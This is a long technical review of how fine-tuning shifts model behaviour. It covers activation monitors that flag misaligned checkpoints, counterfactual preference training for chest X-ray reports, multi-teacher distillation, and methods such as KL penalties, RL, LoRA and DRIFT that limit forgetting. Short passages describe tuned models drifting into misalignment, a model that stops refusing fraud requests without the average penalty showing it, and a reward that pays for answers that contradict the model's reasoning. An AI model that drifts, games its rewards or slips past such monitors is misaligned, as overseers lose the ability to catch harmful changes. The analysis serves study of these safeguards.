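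In tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets not used to fit it, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). A monitor based on a single persona vector for "evil" missed 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints but raised false alarms on 25.5% of safe ones. Training loss, which developers already track, missed 47% of dangerous checkpoints.

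Nearly half of the checkpoints in this test were dangerous, which would be unusual in ordinary tuning. If only 1 in 100 were dangerous, the same error rates would produce about two false alarms for every correct one. That ratio could still be acceptable if each alarm leads only to a fuller test of the model's answers.

The monitor gave little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before misaligned answers crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. Its main advantage is that, once calibrated, it needs no written answers or judge for each check.

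The monitor can distinguish harmful tuning from harmless tuning. Nghiem and colleagues tuned the models on either dangerous or safe advice in response to the same questions about extreme sports. In one model, safe advice moved the activations 72% as far as dangerous advice did. Across all four models, the monitor still missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and had a false-alarm rate of 0.9%.

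Calibration does not always carry over to a new setting. When Nghiem and colleagues updated all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a larger Qwen model, it missed all of them before recalibration and 16.4% afterwards. It also failed on models that were already misaligned before tuning began. Calibration requires examples of dangerous tuning, so a team has to produce some misaligned models first.

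These methods require access to the model's activations, which commercial services rarely provide, so outside customers usually cannot use them. Internal monitoring also cannot detect a revised guideline, because the model has not changed.

### An order of checks for a tuned model

Before fine-tuning a model, a team should save the current version and prepare two sets of questions, one about the domain and one about general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Running the saved version twice on both sets shows how much the answers vary by chance. A team that tunes models often and has access to their weights can also calibrate a trait monitor and use it to decide which checkpoints need full testing. For a single tuning run, testing the answers directly probably takes less work.

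Before release, the team should test both versions of the model on the same questions with the settings users will have, and repeat the test with reasoning off if anyone might turn it off. The team should examine each behaviour separately. Tests with edited reasoning traces are worth the extra work if doctors or other reviewers will rely on the written reasoning.

After release, someone should keep a list of the guidelines behind the training labels and check them for revisions. This takes little effort and can catch changes that no test on unlabelled inputs can detect. Experts should also label a random sample of recent cases at regular intervals. An input monitor can show when to label more, but its alarm alone is a poor reason to retrain. Someone should also rerun the fixed questions whenever the provider, the prompt or the reasoning setting changes.

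If accuracy falls, the team can run the failed cases several times on the saved version of the model. If that version answers them correctly, the tuning or a later update probably caused the problem. If it fails too, experts should relabel some of the old training cases under the current rules. If the new labels differ from the old ones, the correct answers have changed, and the training data need correcting before reuse. If the labels are the same, the likely cause is a new kind of input, and the team can keep the old examples and add new ones.

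## Does training against counterfactual reasoning limit harmful drift?

A team that finds drift can correct its training data, but training the model to drift less in the first place would be better. Yang and colleagues (2025) propose Counterfactual Preference Optimization (CPO), which pairs each correct X-ray report with a plausible wrong one and trains the model to prefer the correct one. CPO made a chest X-ray model noticeably more accurate on one benchmark, but it is much less clear that the model improved because its reasoning drifted less.

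### Writing a plausible wrong report

CPO needs wrong reports that read like real ones. To produce them, Yang and colleagues use a concept graph, which for chest X-rays links 12 diseases to 53 attributes describing the shape, density and location of what appears on the image. Each link marks an attribute as associated with a disease, irrelevant to it or incompatible with it.

They then prompted Med-PaLM, a medical language model from Google, with a radiologist's report, the concept graph and the name of a disease. They asked the model for a counterfactual report that showed this disease and kept the original format.

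In an invented example, the radiologist describes a hazy opacity in the right middle lobe, finds no air around the lung and concludes that the patient has pneumonia. When asked to rewrite the report for a pneumothorax instead, the language model removes the opacity, adds a thin line at the edge of the lung with no lung markings beyond it, and concludes that air has collected there. The new report is consistent with itself and with the graph, but not with the X-ray.

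Yang and colleagues produced 320,416 counterfactual traces from MIMIC-CXR, covering its 14 labels, and released them as the CXR-CounterFact dataset. They include the prompt in their description of the dataset but don't mention any check by radiologists. The lack of a check could matter for uncertain cases. If a radiologist wrote that an opacity "may represent pneumonia", a counterfactual report that diagnoses pneumonia could be right, but CPO would still train the model to reject it.

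### The loss for one pair

CPO uses the standard DPO loss. For an image $v$, a prompt $l$, the radiologist's report $t^+$ and the counterfactual report $t^-$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(t^+ \mid v,l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t^+ \mid v,l)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(t^- \mid v,l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t^- \mid v,l)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model after SFT, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. A larger $\beta$ keeps $\pi_\theta$ closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

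Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the radiologist's report and halves that of the counterfactual. The logarithms now differ by $\ln 4$, or 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is $-\ln \sigma(0.139)$, or 0.626. If training instead makes the radiologist's report 100 times more likely and the counterfactual 100 times less likely, the loss drops to 0.335. Such large factors are realistic for whole reports, because a 200-token report becomes 100 times more likely when each token becomes 2.3% more likely.

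The loss depends only on how the likelihood of one report changes relative to the other. It would also be 0.626 if the radiologist's report became half as likely and the counterfactual an eighth as likely. A falling loss therefore does not guarantee that the model has become more likely to write the correct report.

A model could also lower the loss by using writing style instead of the X-ray. Radiologists wrote every preferred report and Med-PaLM wrote every rejected one, so any feature of Med-PaLM's style that remained despite the instruction to keep the format would distinguish the two. Having Med-PaLM rewrite the correct reports as well would remove this difference.

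The loss also does not automatically remove a spurious correlation. In the two-hospital example, 80% of the first hospital's patients with a pleural effusion had pneumonia, and the signs in the lung tissue gave the correct diagnosis for 75%. Suppose each counterfactual for these patients reverses the pneumonia diagnosis and changes nothing else. A model that always prefers the report with a pneumonia diagnosis would then choose correctly in 80 of every 100 pairs, compared with 75 if it relied on the lung tissue, so CPO would reward the same shortcut as ordinary training.

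Balancing the pairs, so that half of the preferred reports mention pneumonia, would remove the incentive. The concept graph might not help, because the group extracted it from MIMIC-CXR too, and a graph built from one hospital's reports can include that hospital's misleading associations.

### Accuracy on five findings

Yang and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MIMIC-CXR with SFT, then applied CPO. They tested the model on MS-CXR-T, a benchmark with 1,326 cases and five findings. To separate the effects of counterfactuals and reasoning, they also trained one version with DPO on reasoning traces without counterfactuals, and another with counterfactuals on diagnoses alone. The last row shows CPO++, the extended method from the group's 2026 paper. All figures are percentages.

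| Training after SFT | Consolidation | Pneumonia | Pleural effusion | Oedema | Pneumothorax | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 76.5 | 95.9 | 73.8 |
| DPO with reasoning | 58.4 | 75.0 | 71.2 | 75.5 | 94.4 | 74.9 |
| Counterfactuals without reasoning | 70.5 | 77.3 | 72.7 | 75.8 | 95.2 | 78.3 |
| CPO (counterfactuals and reasoning) | 77.7 | 87.4 | 72.7 | 75.3 | 95.8 | 81.8 |
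| CPO++ | 77.0 | 87.6 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 95.4 | 83.3 |

All of CPO's gain over SFT came from consolidation and pneumonia. These two conditions often occur together, so this fits the idea that counterfactuals teach a model to separate correlated diseases.

But 4.5 of the 8 points gained came without any reasoning in the training data. In that version, the model only learned to prefer a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, so better reasoning traces aren't needed to explain its improvement. Less reasoning drift might explain the other 3.5 points, which came from adding reasoning to the training data.

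Some of the gain over SFT could come from extra training, because SFT lasted 660 steps and CPO added 7,750. According to the appendix to the 2025 paper, the image encoder and the text decoder stayed frozen during CPO. If so, CPO could change only the layers that pass image information to the language model, and the model may have learned to read the X-rays better without learning to reason differently.

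DPO is a fairer comparison than SFT, but the group reports two results for it. The 2025 paper reports 74.9%, while the 2026 paper and Yang and colleagues' project page report 76.4%. According to the project page, the higher score used random rejected examples. The 2025 paper does not specify which rejected examples it used in the comparison, so the difference could come from the choice of examples or from variation between training runs.

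CPO beats DPO by 6.9 points with the lower score and 5.4 with the higher one. The 1.5-point discrepancy is as large as the improvement from CPO to CPO++.

The project page calls CPO's improvements statistically significant, but neither it nor the first version of the paper reports repeated runs, confidence intervals or a significance test. If every case has a label for a given finding, an accuracy of 80% on 1,326 cases has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way, so the choice of cases probably doesn't explain the large gains on consolidation and pneumonia. Measuring how much the results vary between runs would require repeated training.

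Random rejected examples are also a weak baseline, because a random report may describe a condition that looks nothing like the patient's, whereas a counterfactual keeps most of the original report. A better comparison would use real reports from patients with similar findings but different diagnoses. If those worked as well as the counterfactuals, the benefit would come from choosing difficult examples, and the concept graph and the causal theory behind it would be unnecessary.

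*CheXPO*, a separate project, combined counterfactual rationales with a search for difficult examples and reports a relative improvement of 8.93% using data from only 5% of its SFT samples. This makes it more plausible that counterfactuals help, but the figure measures the combined effect of the search and the counterfactuals. Yang and colleagues' paper passed peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, but no known study has independently replicated its experiments.

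### Comparisons with other systems

The 2025 paper also claims a lead of 12.6 points over CoCa-CXR, the best of seven earlier systems on MS-CXR-T, but those systems may have performed a different task. The benchmark comes from a paper on temporal structure, and researchers designed several of the systems to track changes between one X-ray and the next. One of them, CheXRelNet, scores between 36% and 49% on the five findings, which is worse than random guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions about disease. Its scores would make more sense if it had to decide whether each finding had improved, worsened or stayed the same.

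Another problem is that the test set, MS-CXR-T, comes from MIMIC-CXR, as does the training data, so the patients and reporting habits are similar. If some of the test patients were also in the training set, the model could have learned from their other X-rays. Even without overlap, a model that relied on the hospital's mix of diseases could do well on this test, as the invented model did at the first of the two hospitals.

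Counterfactuals made less difference to the quality of the written reports. The 2025 paper highlighted CPO's lead over earlier report-writing systems on three measures of overlap with the radiologist's wording, and attributed it to reasoning that resisted drift. But the 2026 paper added results for ordinary DPO, which had nearly the same lead on two of these measures and a larger one on METEOR, which accepts synonyms. DPO scored 0.260 on METEOR, CPO 0.236 and the best earlier system in the 2025 comparison 0.175. The advantage over those systems therefore does not depend on counterfactuals.

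### Adding images and the model's own reasoning

*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) points out that most preference data do not come from the model being trained. This is a general problem with preference training, and it applies to CPO. Qwen might never have written Med-PaLM's wrong reports, in which case learning to reject them would do little to correct Qwen's own mistakes.

In CPO++, Yang and colleagues have the model write its own counterfactuals. It produces a reasoning trace for an X-ray, then uses the concept graph to replace important attributes with ones that imply a different diagnosis. This removes the need for a second language model. The examples should also be closer to what the model would naturally write, although those made before training can still become outdated as the model changes.

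CPO++ also adds what the group calls counterfactual images. These are unedited X-rays of other patients that share the original's main attributes but differ in detail. The model receives correct reasoning about one X-ray and has to choose the X-ray that the reasoning describes. If it picks another patient's X-ray, that image paired with the reasoning becomes a rejected example.

This is a promising addition because the words are identical in the right and wrong combinations, so a model cannot tell them apart by writing style and has to use the image. "Counterfactual" is a loose term here, though, because a true counterfactual image would show the same patient with one finding changed. Another patient's X-ray also differs in body shape, positioning and perhaps the scanner. Some rejected X-rays may even fit the reasoning, since the same description could be correct for two patients who both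 have an opacity in the right middle lobe.

CPO++ scored 1.5 points higher than CPO on average, with most of the gain in pleural effusion (5.4 points) and oedema (3.1). According to the 2026 paper, text and image counterfactuals each helped on their own and worked best together. The experiment does not support the paper's conclusion that the combination reaches a "theoretical upper limit".

Yang and colleagues also returned to the X-ray on which replacing "lung opacity" with "opacity" had reversed three diagnoses. After CPO++, the model's attention stayed on the relevant parts of the lung when they made the same replacement. This is encouraging, but it is only one image. Counting reversed diagnoses over hundreds of traces would be more informative, since CPO was meant to correct these reversals.

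### A test with misleading reasoning

The 2026 paper tested robustness most directly by adding counterfactual reasoning to the MS-CXR-T prompts and raising its share in steps to 80%. The DPO model's average accuracy fell sharply, while the CPO++ model's stayed almost flat throughout. On pneumothorax, which is usually easy to see, the DPO model's performance held up with small amounts of misleading text but collapsed at 80%.

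The result shows that the CPO++ model had learned to withstand this kind of misleading text. But the text resembled the rejected examples used to train that model, and the DPO model had not been trained on anything similar. A fairer test of general robustness would use other kinds of error, such as a wrong patient history or the invented facts that von Recum and colleagues inserted into traces.

A flat line also has two possible explanations. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model bases its reasoning on the X-ray, but a model that ignored all reasoning in the prompt would produce the same line. To tell the difference, the experimenters could also insert helpful reasoning, such as a correct hint about a faint opacity, which should help a model that weighs the text against the image but not one that ignores the text.

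### X-rays from elsewhere

Tests on X-rays from other sources are better suited to detecting spurious correlations. The 2025 paper tested models on six such collections without further training. It measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to a random patient without it, expressed here out of 100. CPO beat CARZero, the best earlier system, on all six, by between 0.2 points on CheXpert and 1.4 on PadChest20. CPO++ improved on CPO by 0.3 to 1.3 points on the four collections that the 2026 paper includes.

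CPO wins on every collection, which is better evidence than winning on one, but the margins are small and have no confidence intervals. ChestXDet10 has only 661 X-rays in this test, so CPO's half-point lead there could easily be chance.

The results also contain apparent errors. Two of the earlier systems, CheXzero and MedKLIP, have identical scores on all six collections, which suggests somebody copied one row into the other. The 2026 paper repeats the CPO scores but labels them accuracy instead of AUC. The two measures can differ greatly. If 5% of patients have a condition, a model that never diagnoses it has an accuracy of 95% but an AUC of 50.

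More importantly, the 2025 comparison omits scores for Qwen after SFT or ordinary DPO, so the model might have matched CARZero before it was trained on any counterfactuals. The 2026 paper compares CPO++ with DPO, but reports only an average across collections. Results for each hospital would be useful, because an average can hide opposite changes like those that Berger and colleagues found at two outside hospitals.

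### Driving

Yang and colleagues also applied both methods to driving, replacing diseases and their signs with cars and their attributes. On BDD-X, where models must explain what a driver is doing and why, CPO++ scored 1.045 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap that gives more weight to distinctive words. The best earlier system, HoP, scored 1.022, and plain CPO scored 0.990.

CPO++ scored higher than ADAPT, an older system, in both easy and hard scenes, but both systems lost almost the same proportion of their score in the hard scenes. CPO++ fell 47%, from 1.208 to 0.642, and ADAPT fell 48%. The 2026 paper nevertheless describes CPO++ as exceptionally resilient in difficult scenes, while saying that ADAPT's score "plummets".

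On CODA-LM, a set of 500 unusual road situations, CPO++ scored 68.8 out of 100 with a language model as judge. The next best system scored 66.0, and plain CPO was roughly level with an older driving model. On 216 examples from DriveLM, which the models had not trained on, CPO++ scored 40.0, compared with 38.2 for the driving model Dolphins and 36.4 for CPO.

These results suggest that the extended method can work outside medicine. They provide little evidence about the effect of counterfactuals themselves, because none of the driving comparisons includes the same model after SFT or DPO alone. Plain CPO's mixed results also make it unlikely that counterfactual text alone is enough to beat specialised systems.

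### No change over time

Yang and colleagues describe their training as "non-stationary", which normally means that a distribution changes over time. In the X-ray experiments, the term means that some diseases in MIMIC-CXR are much rarer than others and that many diagnoses are uncertain. Both features make learning harder, but they can exist in a dataset that never changes. The researchers do not train a model on older records and test it on newer ones, or change the correct answers halfway through.

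*Right Now, Wrong Then* studied preferences that changed during training. Its method, which accounts for the age of each label, chose the currently preferred response more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore age. When preferences stayed the same, it did as well as ordinary DPO.

CPO has no comparable way of dealing with old labels. Like ordinary DPO, it would keep favouring the radiologists' earlier reports after doctors redefined a disease. CPO might limit reasoning drift, but it does not protect against concept drift in the strict sense.

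### Learning from teachers that disagree

The same group has also tried to create wrong examples from disagreements between models. Companies often train a small "student" model on reasoning traces from larger "teacher" models. When the teachers contradict each other, the student may learn their mistakes as well as their strengths. Yang, Lu and Yu (2025) proposed a remedy, Autonomous Preference Optimization (APO), in *Learning from All*. The revised paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as *Turning Drift into Constraint*.

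APO first trains the student on traces from all the teachers, using supervised fine-tuning. In theory, the best imitation is the average of the teachers' distributions, so if four of six equally weighted teachers place a problem in the right lung, the student will do so two-thirds of the time. The project page for *Turning Drift into Constraint* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows a student trained this way mistakenly inferring a collapsed lung from an area that looked darker than normal, although collapsed tissue looks whiter.

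The student then reads all the teachers' traces for an X-ray and writes a new one based on what they have in common. This consensus trace, $t^+$, becomes the preferred example, while the teachers' traces, $\tau^1$ to $\tau^N$, become the rejected ones. *Turning Drift into Constraint* defines the probability of preferring the consensus as

$$P = \frac{e^{r(t^+)}}{e^{r(t^+)} + \sum_{u=1}^{N} e^{r(\tau^u)}}, \qquad r(t) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(t \mid v,l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{st}}(t \mid v,l)}$$

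where $\pi_{\mathrm{st}}$ is the student after SFT. The loss is $-\ln P$. With one teacher, this is the DPO loss. With seven teachers, $P$ starts at 1/8 and the loss at 2.08. If training doubles the probability of the consensus and halves that of every teacher's trace, the loss falls to 1.96 when $\beta = 0.1$.

The method relies on the consensus being better than the individual traces, and the group's own example shows how this can fail. A radiologist reported a collapse in the lower left lung. Of the seven teachers, four placed the collapse on the right and two on the left, while Moonshot's model gave only general information. A consensus that followed the majority would choose the wrong side. Because the loss treats every teacher's trace as a rejected example, it would also reject the two that chose the correct side.

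APO's student, a 7-billion-parameter model, nevertheless had a higher average accuracy on MS-CXR-T than any of its teachers:

| | Consolidation | Pleural effusion | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax | Oedema | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APO student | 84% | 67% | 78% | 96% | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 68% | 89% | 90% | 52% | 75% |
| Best teacher for each finding | 89% | 69% | 89% | 97% | 72% | 83% |

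The student had the highest average accuracy because it had no very low scores, though it was not the best on any single finding. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was the most accurate on consolidation but reached only 15% on pneumothorax and oedema. Combining several unreliable teachers into a steadier student is useful, and the paper claims that APO needs only 10% of the data that standard methods typically use.

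The comparison with GPT-5 is less impressive than it looks because the student had trained on MIMIC-CXR, the source of the test, while the teachers were general models. The group's earlier Qwen model reached 73.8% on the same benchmark after SFT alone, only about a point below GPT-5. The released examples also label two of the teachers as GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, which are small and inexpensive. If the group used the same versions in the test, the student beat GPT-5-nano, not the full GPT-5.

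The paper's claim that APO works without correct labels is also doubtful. The published examples from CXR-MAX, the group's dataset of 170,982 teacher traces, read like explanations of diagnoses that the teachers already had. Several begin by listing evidence for "the diagnoses of atelectasis and pleural effusion", the two conditions in the radiologist's report. If the prompts took these diagnoses from MIMIC-CXR's labels, the student learned from the correct answers too. That would help explain why it outperformed its teachers, which had to diagnose the test X-rays without such help.

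## Which other training choices limit drift, and what do they cost?

Counterfactual training teaches a model to reject particular wrong reports. Other methods limit drift more broadly, but each also makes some useful changes harder. A KL penalty keeps the model's outputs close to those of a reference model, replay keeps old examples in the training data, and low-rank adapters leave the original weights unchanged.

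### A penalty for moving away

A KL-penalised objective is the expected reward minus $\gamma$ times the divergence from the tuned model to the reference model. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, use a standard formula for the policy that maximises it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\gamma}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by $e^{1/\gamma}$. The table applies this to the patient with a reading of 135. For this patient, the reference model gives the new diagnosis, hypertension, a probability of 0.1.

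| $\gamma$ | Probability of the correct answer | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

The same coefficient holds a model back much more when the reference model is confident. If the reference model gave hypertension a probability of 0.001, the best policy at $\gamma = 0.2$ would choose it only 13% of the time. A KL penalty is therefore strongest against unlearning a rule the model knows well, which is exactly what a revised guideline requires. (Sullivan and Koller's theorem that capping language drift caps the reward describes a similar trade-off.)

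Developers usually average the divergence over the training prompts, which can hide a large change on rare ones. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for help with a fraud. The reference model refuses it 99% of the time, the tuned model refuses it 1% of the time, and nothing else changes. If we count only whether the model refuses, the divergence on the fraud prompt is 4.5, but the average over all the prompts is 0.0045. The average would be slightly higher, at 0.005, if every prompt instead involved a harmless yes-or-no choice and tuning raised the chance of a yes from 50% to 55%. If no training prompt mentions fraud, the penalty doesn't cover those requests.

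The penalty may also limit forgetting less than its popularity suggests. Chen and colleagues trained models using GRPO with the penalty ($\gamma = 0.05$) and without it, and found a similar balance between learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

### Learning from the model's own outputs

RFT may also preserve old abilities because the model learns from text it wrote itself, which is called on-policy training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared on-policy RL with SFT by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. The RL models improved on the new task with almost no change in their scores on six older benchmarks, while the SFT models improved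 only by losing some of their earlier abilities.

A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model answers a sum with "4" 60% of the time, "four" 20% of the time and a wrong number 20% of the time. After RFT that rewards any correct answer, the model can answer "4" 75% of the time and "four" 25% of the time, which keeps their original ratio. If the model is instead trained with SFT on examples that all have the answer "four", it learns to write "four" every time. Both tuned models are always right, but the divergence from the tuned model to the original is 0.22 after RFT and 1.61 after SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL reaches the fully correct policy closest to the original model by this measure.

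They also found that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. They first trained a small image network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how well it still recognised clothing. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in the language models. When they gave the small network the correct labels closest to its original outputs, it forgot even less with SFT than with RL, so RL is not the only way to keep a model close to the original.

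The exact role of KL divergence is less certain. The theorem concerns the divergence from the tuned model to the original, while the predictor uses the opposite direction. In the image experiment, the two directions explained 93% and 96% of the variation, giving little reason to prefer either. Chen and colleagues report that the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. Even a good prediction of average forgetting on six benchmarks would not rule out a large change on a rare request.

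On-policy training has a drawback when the correct answer is new to the model. If the model gives the new diagnosis with probability 0.001, a group of 16 responses has only a 1.6% chance of containing it. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group in which every response is wrong, whereas SFT can teach it the diagnosis directly from an example.

Preference training on prepared pairs of good and bad answers may not share RL's advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses such pairs, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Yang and colleagues' counterfactual method also uses prepared pairs, so it could have the same weakness.

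### Does SFT have to forget?

Chen and colleagues also found much less forgetting with RL. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on one task at a time and measured its average loss of accuracy on the others. All figures are percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| New task | Gain from SFT | Loss elsewhere | Gain from GRPO | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
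| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

SFT's one advantage was that it taught instruction-following better, including for Qwen2.5-7B, which gained 24.2 points from SFT and 17.0 from GRPO. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found a similar trade-off on science questions, where RL preserved more of the model's internal circuits but taught the task more slowly.

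Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of SFT's forgetting comes from poor training settings. They lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment, and the batch size, the number of examples used for each adjustment. When Qwen2.5-7B learned to use tools with these settings, it scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of its earlier performance. They also repeated the general-knowledge experiment in the table, which was Chen and colleagues' worst case for SFT, and found that SFT with one combination of settings matched GRPO's gain with practically no forgetting.

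Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate, but their models learned less of the new task, even with more passes through the data. Smaller batches may explain the difference, because they give the model more small updates in each pass.

Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model is given a correct example and guides the model's own attempt. This method was less sensitive to the training settings than SFT, but models trained with it still forgot a lot when the settings were too aggressive, so on-policy training does not guarantee that a model will keep its abilities.

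The choice of teacher also affects forgetting. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, prove that SFT can cause errors on an old task even when every training example is correct. Suppose a model has two phrasings for each diagnosis and chooses the phrasing with the highest score. On an old prompt, both phrasings of "normal" score 1 and both phrasings of "hypertension" score 0. SFT then trains the model to use one phrasing of "hypertension" over the other, which changes their scores on this prompt to 1.5 and −1.5. The average for "hypertension" is still 0, but the model now chooses it over "normal" because one of its phrasings has the highest score.

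In the proof, RFT avoids this problem because both phrasings earn the same reward. But the proof uses a very simple model that, unlike real language models, starts with no preference between phrasings.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives some practical evidence that the choice of teacher matters. After SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B, a Gemma model forgot more broadly than a similarly sized Qwen model, whose own style was probably closer to the teacher's. The tuned Qwen model even beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

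SFT can still do severe damage. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 points on general abilities. For example, Qwen3-8B acknowledged 99.6% of non-food questions before it was tuned on nutrition, but only 10.7% afterwards. A team that chooses settings based only on the new task would probably miss this loss.

Chen and colleagues suggest a way to get much of RL's benefit with less compute. At the start of each pass through the data, the model writes new answers, and SFT uses only the correct ones. This caused little or no forgetting, while using correct answers from the original model alone did not prevent forgetting. The method still needs a way to check the answers, and neither it nor RFT would detect an outdated answer key.

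### Old examples and frozen weights

Replay mixes examples from earlier training into the new data, so training penalizes the model for forgetting them. *HyperRepair* (2026) lists replay among the classical remedies for forgetting. But the main comparisons of SFT and RL above do not include it, so they don't show whether it works better than a lower learning rate.

A hospital that tunes a public model usually doesn't have the original training data, so it would need a substitute for replay. Replay also preserves old rules as well as old abilities. If a fifth of the examples of patients at 135 still have the label "normal", SFT teaches the model to give that answer a fifth of the time, so someone must relabel old cases before reusing them.

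Low-rank adapters limit which weights can change. The most common kind, LoRA, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 64, $B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows, so training adjusts 524,288 weights, about 3% of that number. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on code and maths, and found that LoRA learned less of the new task but preserved more of the model's earlier abilities.

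Training a small number of weights can still change a model's behaviour a lot. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments on emergent misalignment, which used LoRA, one model's average shift was more than half the maximum possible. In Shenfeld and colleagues' image experiment, the size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on the measure.

The order of training may also matter. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that SFT changed the weights much more than RL did in every layer. It suggests that SFT after RL can therefore overwrite what the model learned from RL, which is one reason developers usually do SFT first. A hospital that applies SFT to a finished reasoning model reverses this order, so it has particular reason to test whether the model still reasons well.

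### Transferring reasoning without losing perception

Another approach steers SFT with a second model. In *DRIFT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to give Qwen2.5-VL-7B the reasoning ability of a text-only model based on DeepSeek-R1. (DRIFT stands for Directional Reasoning Injection for Fine-Tuning and is unrelated to concept drift.) Simply merging the two models' weights lowered the vision model's average on maths and logic benchmarks from 44.7% to between 40.3% and 42.8%, depending on the merging method.

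DRIFT instead uses the difference between their weights, $\Delta = \phi_{\mathrm{reason}} - \phi_{\mathrm{VL}}$, to adjust each step of SFT. If $g$ is the ordinary gradient, the main version of the method replaces it with

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{1+\cos(g,\Delta)}{2}\,\|g\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. The extra term cancels a step that would take them directly away from the reasoning model, and is zero when the step already leads directly towards it. For directions in between, it pulls the step partly towards the reasoning model.

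| Benchmark | Original model | SFT | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (visual maths) | 67.9% | 68.7% | 69.9% |
| WeMath, strict scoring (visual maths) | 34.3% | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| RealWorldQA (perception) | 68.62% | 66.79% | 69.15% |
| MMStar (perception) | 64.70% | 62.80% | 65.60% |
| HallusionBench (visual illusions and invented details) | 44.39% | 48.79% | 48.79% |

SFT lowered the scores on RealWorldQA and MMStar, while DRIFT slightly raised them, but the differences are small. On RealWorldQA's 765 questions, SFT led to only 14 fewer correct answers.

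Training DRIFT took about two hours and used 4,000 examples. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a text-only expert, which may not exist for every domain. The expert's weights must also match the vision model's closely enough to subtract one from the other. Some methods that use more training score higher, such as R1-Onevision, which reached 29.9% on the MathVision benchmark, compared with 26.6% for DRIFT. DRIFT also doesn't check whether the reasoning follows from the image, so it could transfer an expert's flaws along with its skill.

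### Starting before fine-tuning

Developers can also reduce how much a model has to change during fine-tuning. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) does this by mixing a small share of domain data into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. This hardly affected general performance after 200 billion tokens, and the models needed less fine-tuning and forgot less. After fine-tuning, a model whose pre-training text was 2% domain data usually beat an ordinary one by several points on questions about music, chemistry or maths. Only organisations that pre-train their own models can do this, though, and they have to know the domain in advance.

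Before their work on reasoning traces, Yang, Lu and Yu studied pre-training in *Adapting Multi-modal Large Language Model to Concept Drift From Pre-training Onwards* (2025). They treat data with a few common categories and many rare ones as gradual drift, and unfamiliar kinds of input as sudden drift. They propose an adapter intended to reduce bias against rare categories and help the model recognise unfamiliar inputs. It is based on the t-distribution, a bell curve that allows more extreme values than the normal curve. Both aims are useful, but they concern imbalance and covariate shift, and a revised guideline would still require new labels.

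### Rewarding thoughts that support the answer

A reward can also keep a model's answer consistent with its reasoning. In *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied models that are given a first-person photo and a request, such as one for something to hold soapy water. The model has to reason about which object would help, then draw a box around it. The usual reward is IoU, which measures the overlap between the model's box and the correct one from 0 to 1. Because this reward depends only on the box, a model can earn the full reward for boxing some tissue paper even after calling it a sponge in its reasoning.

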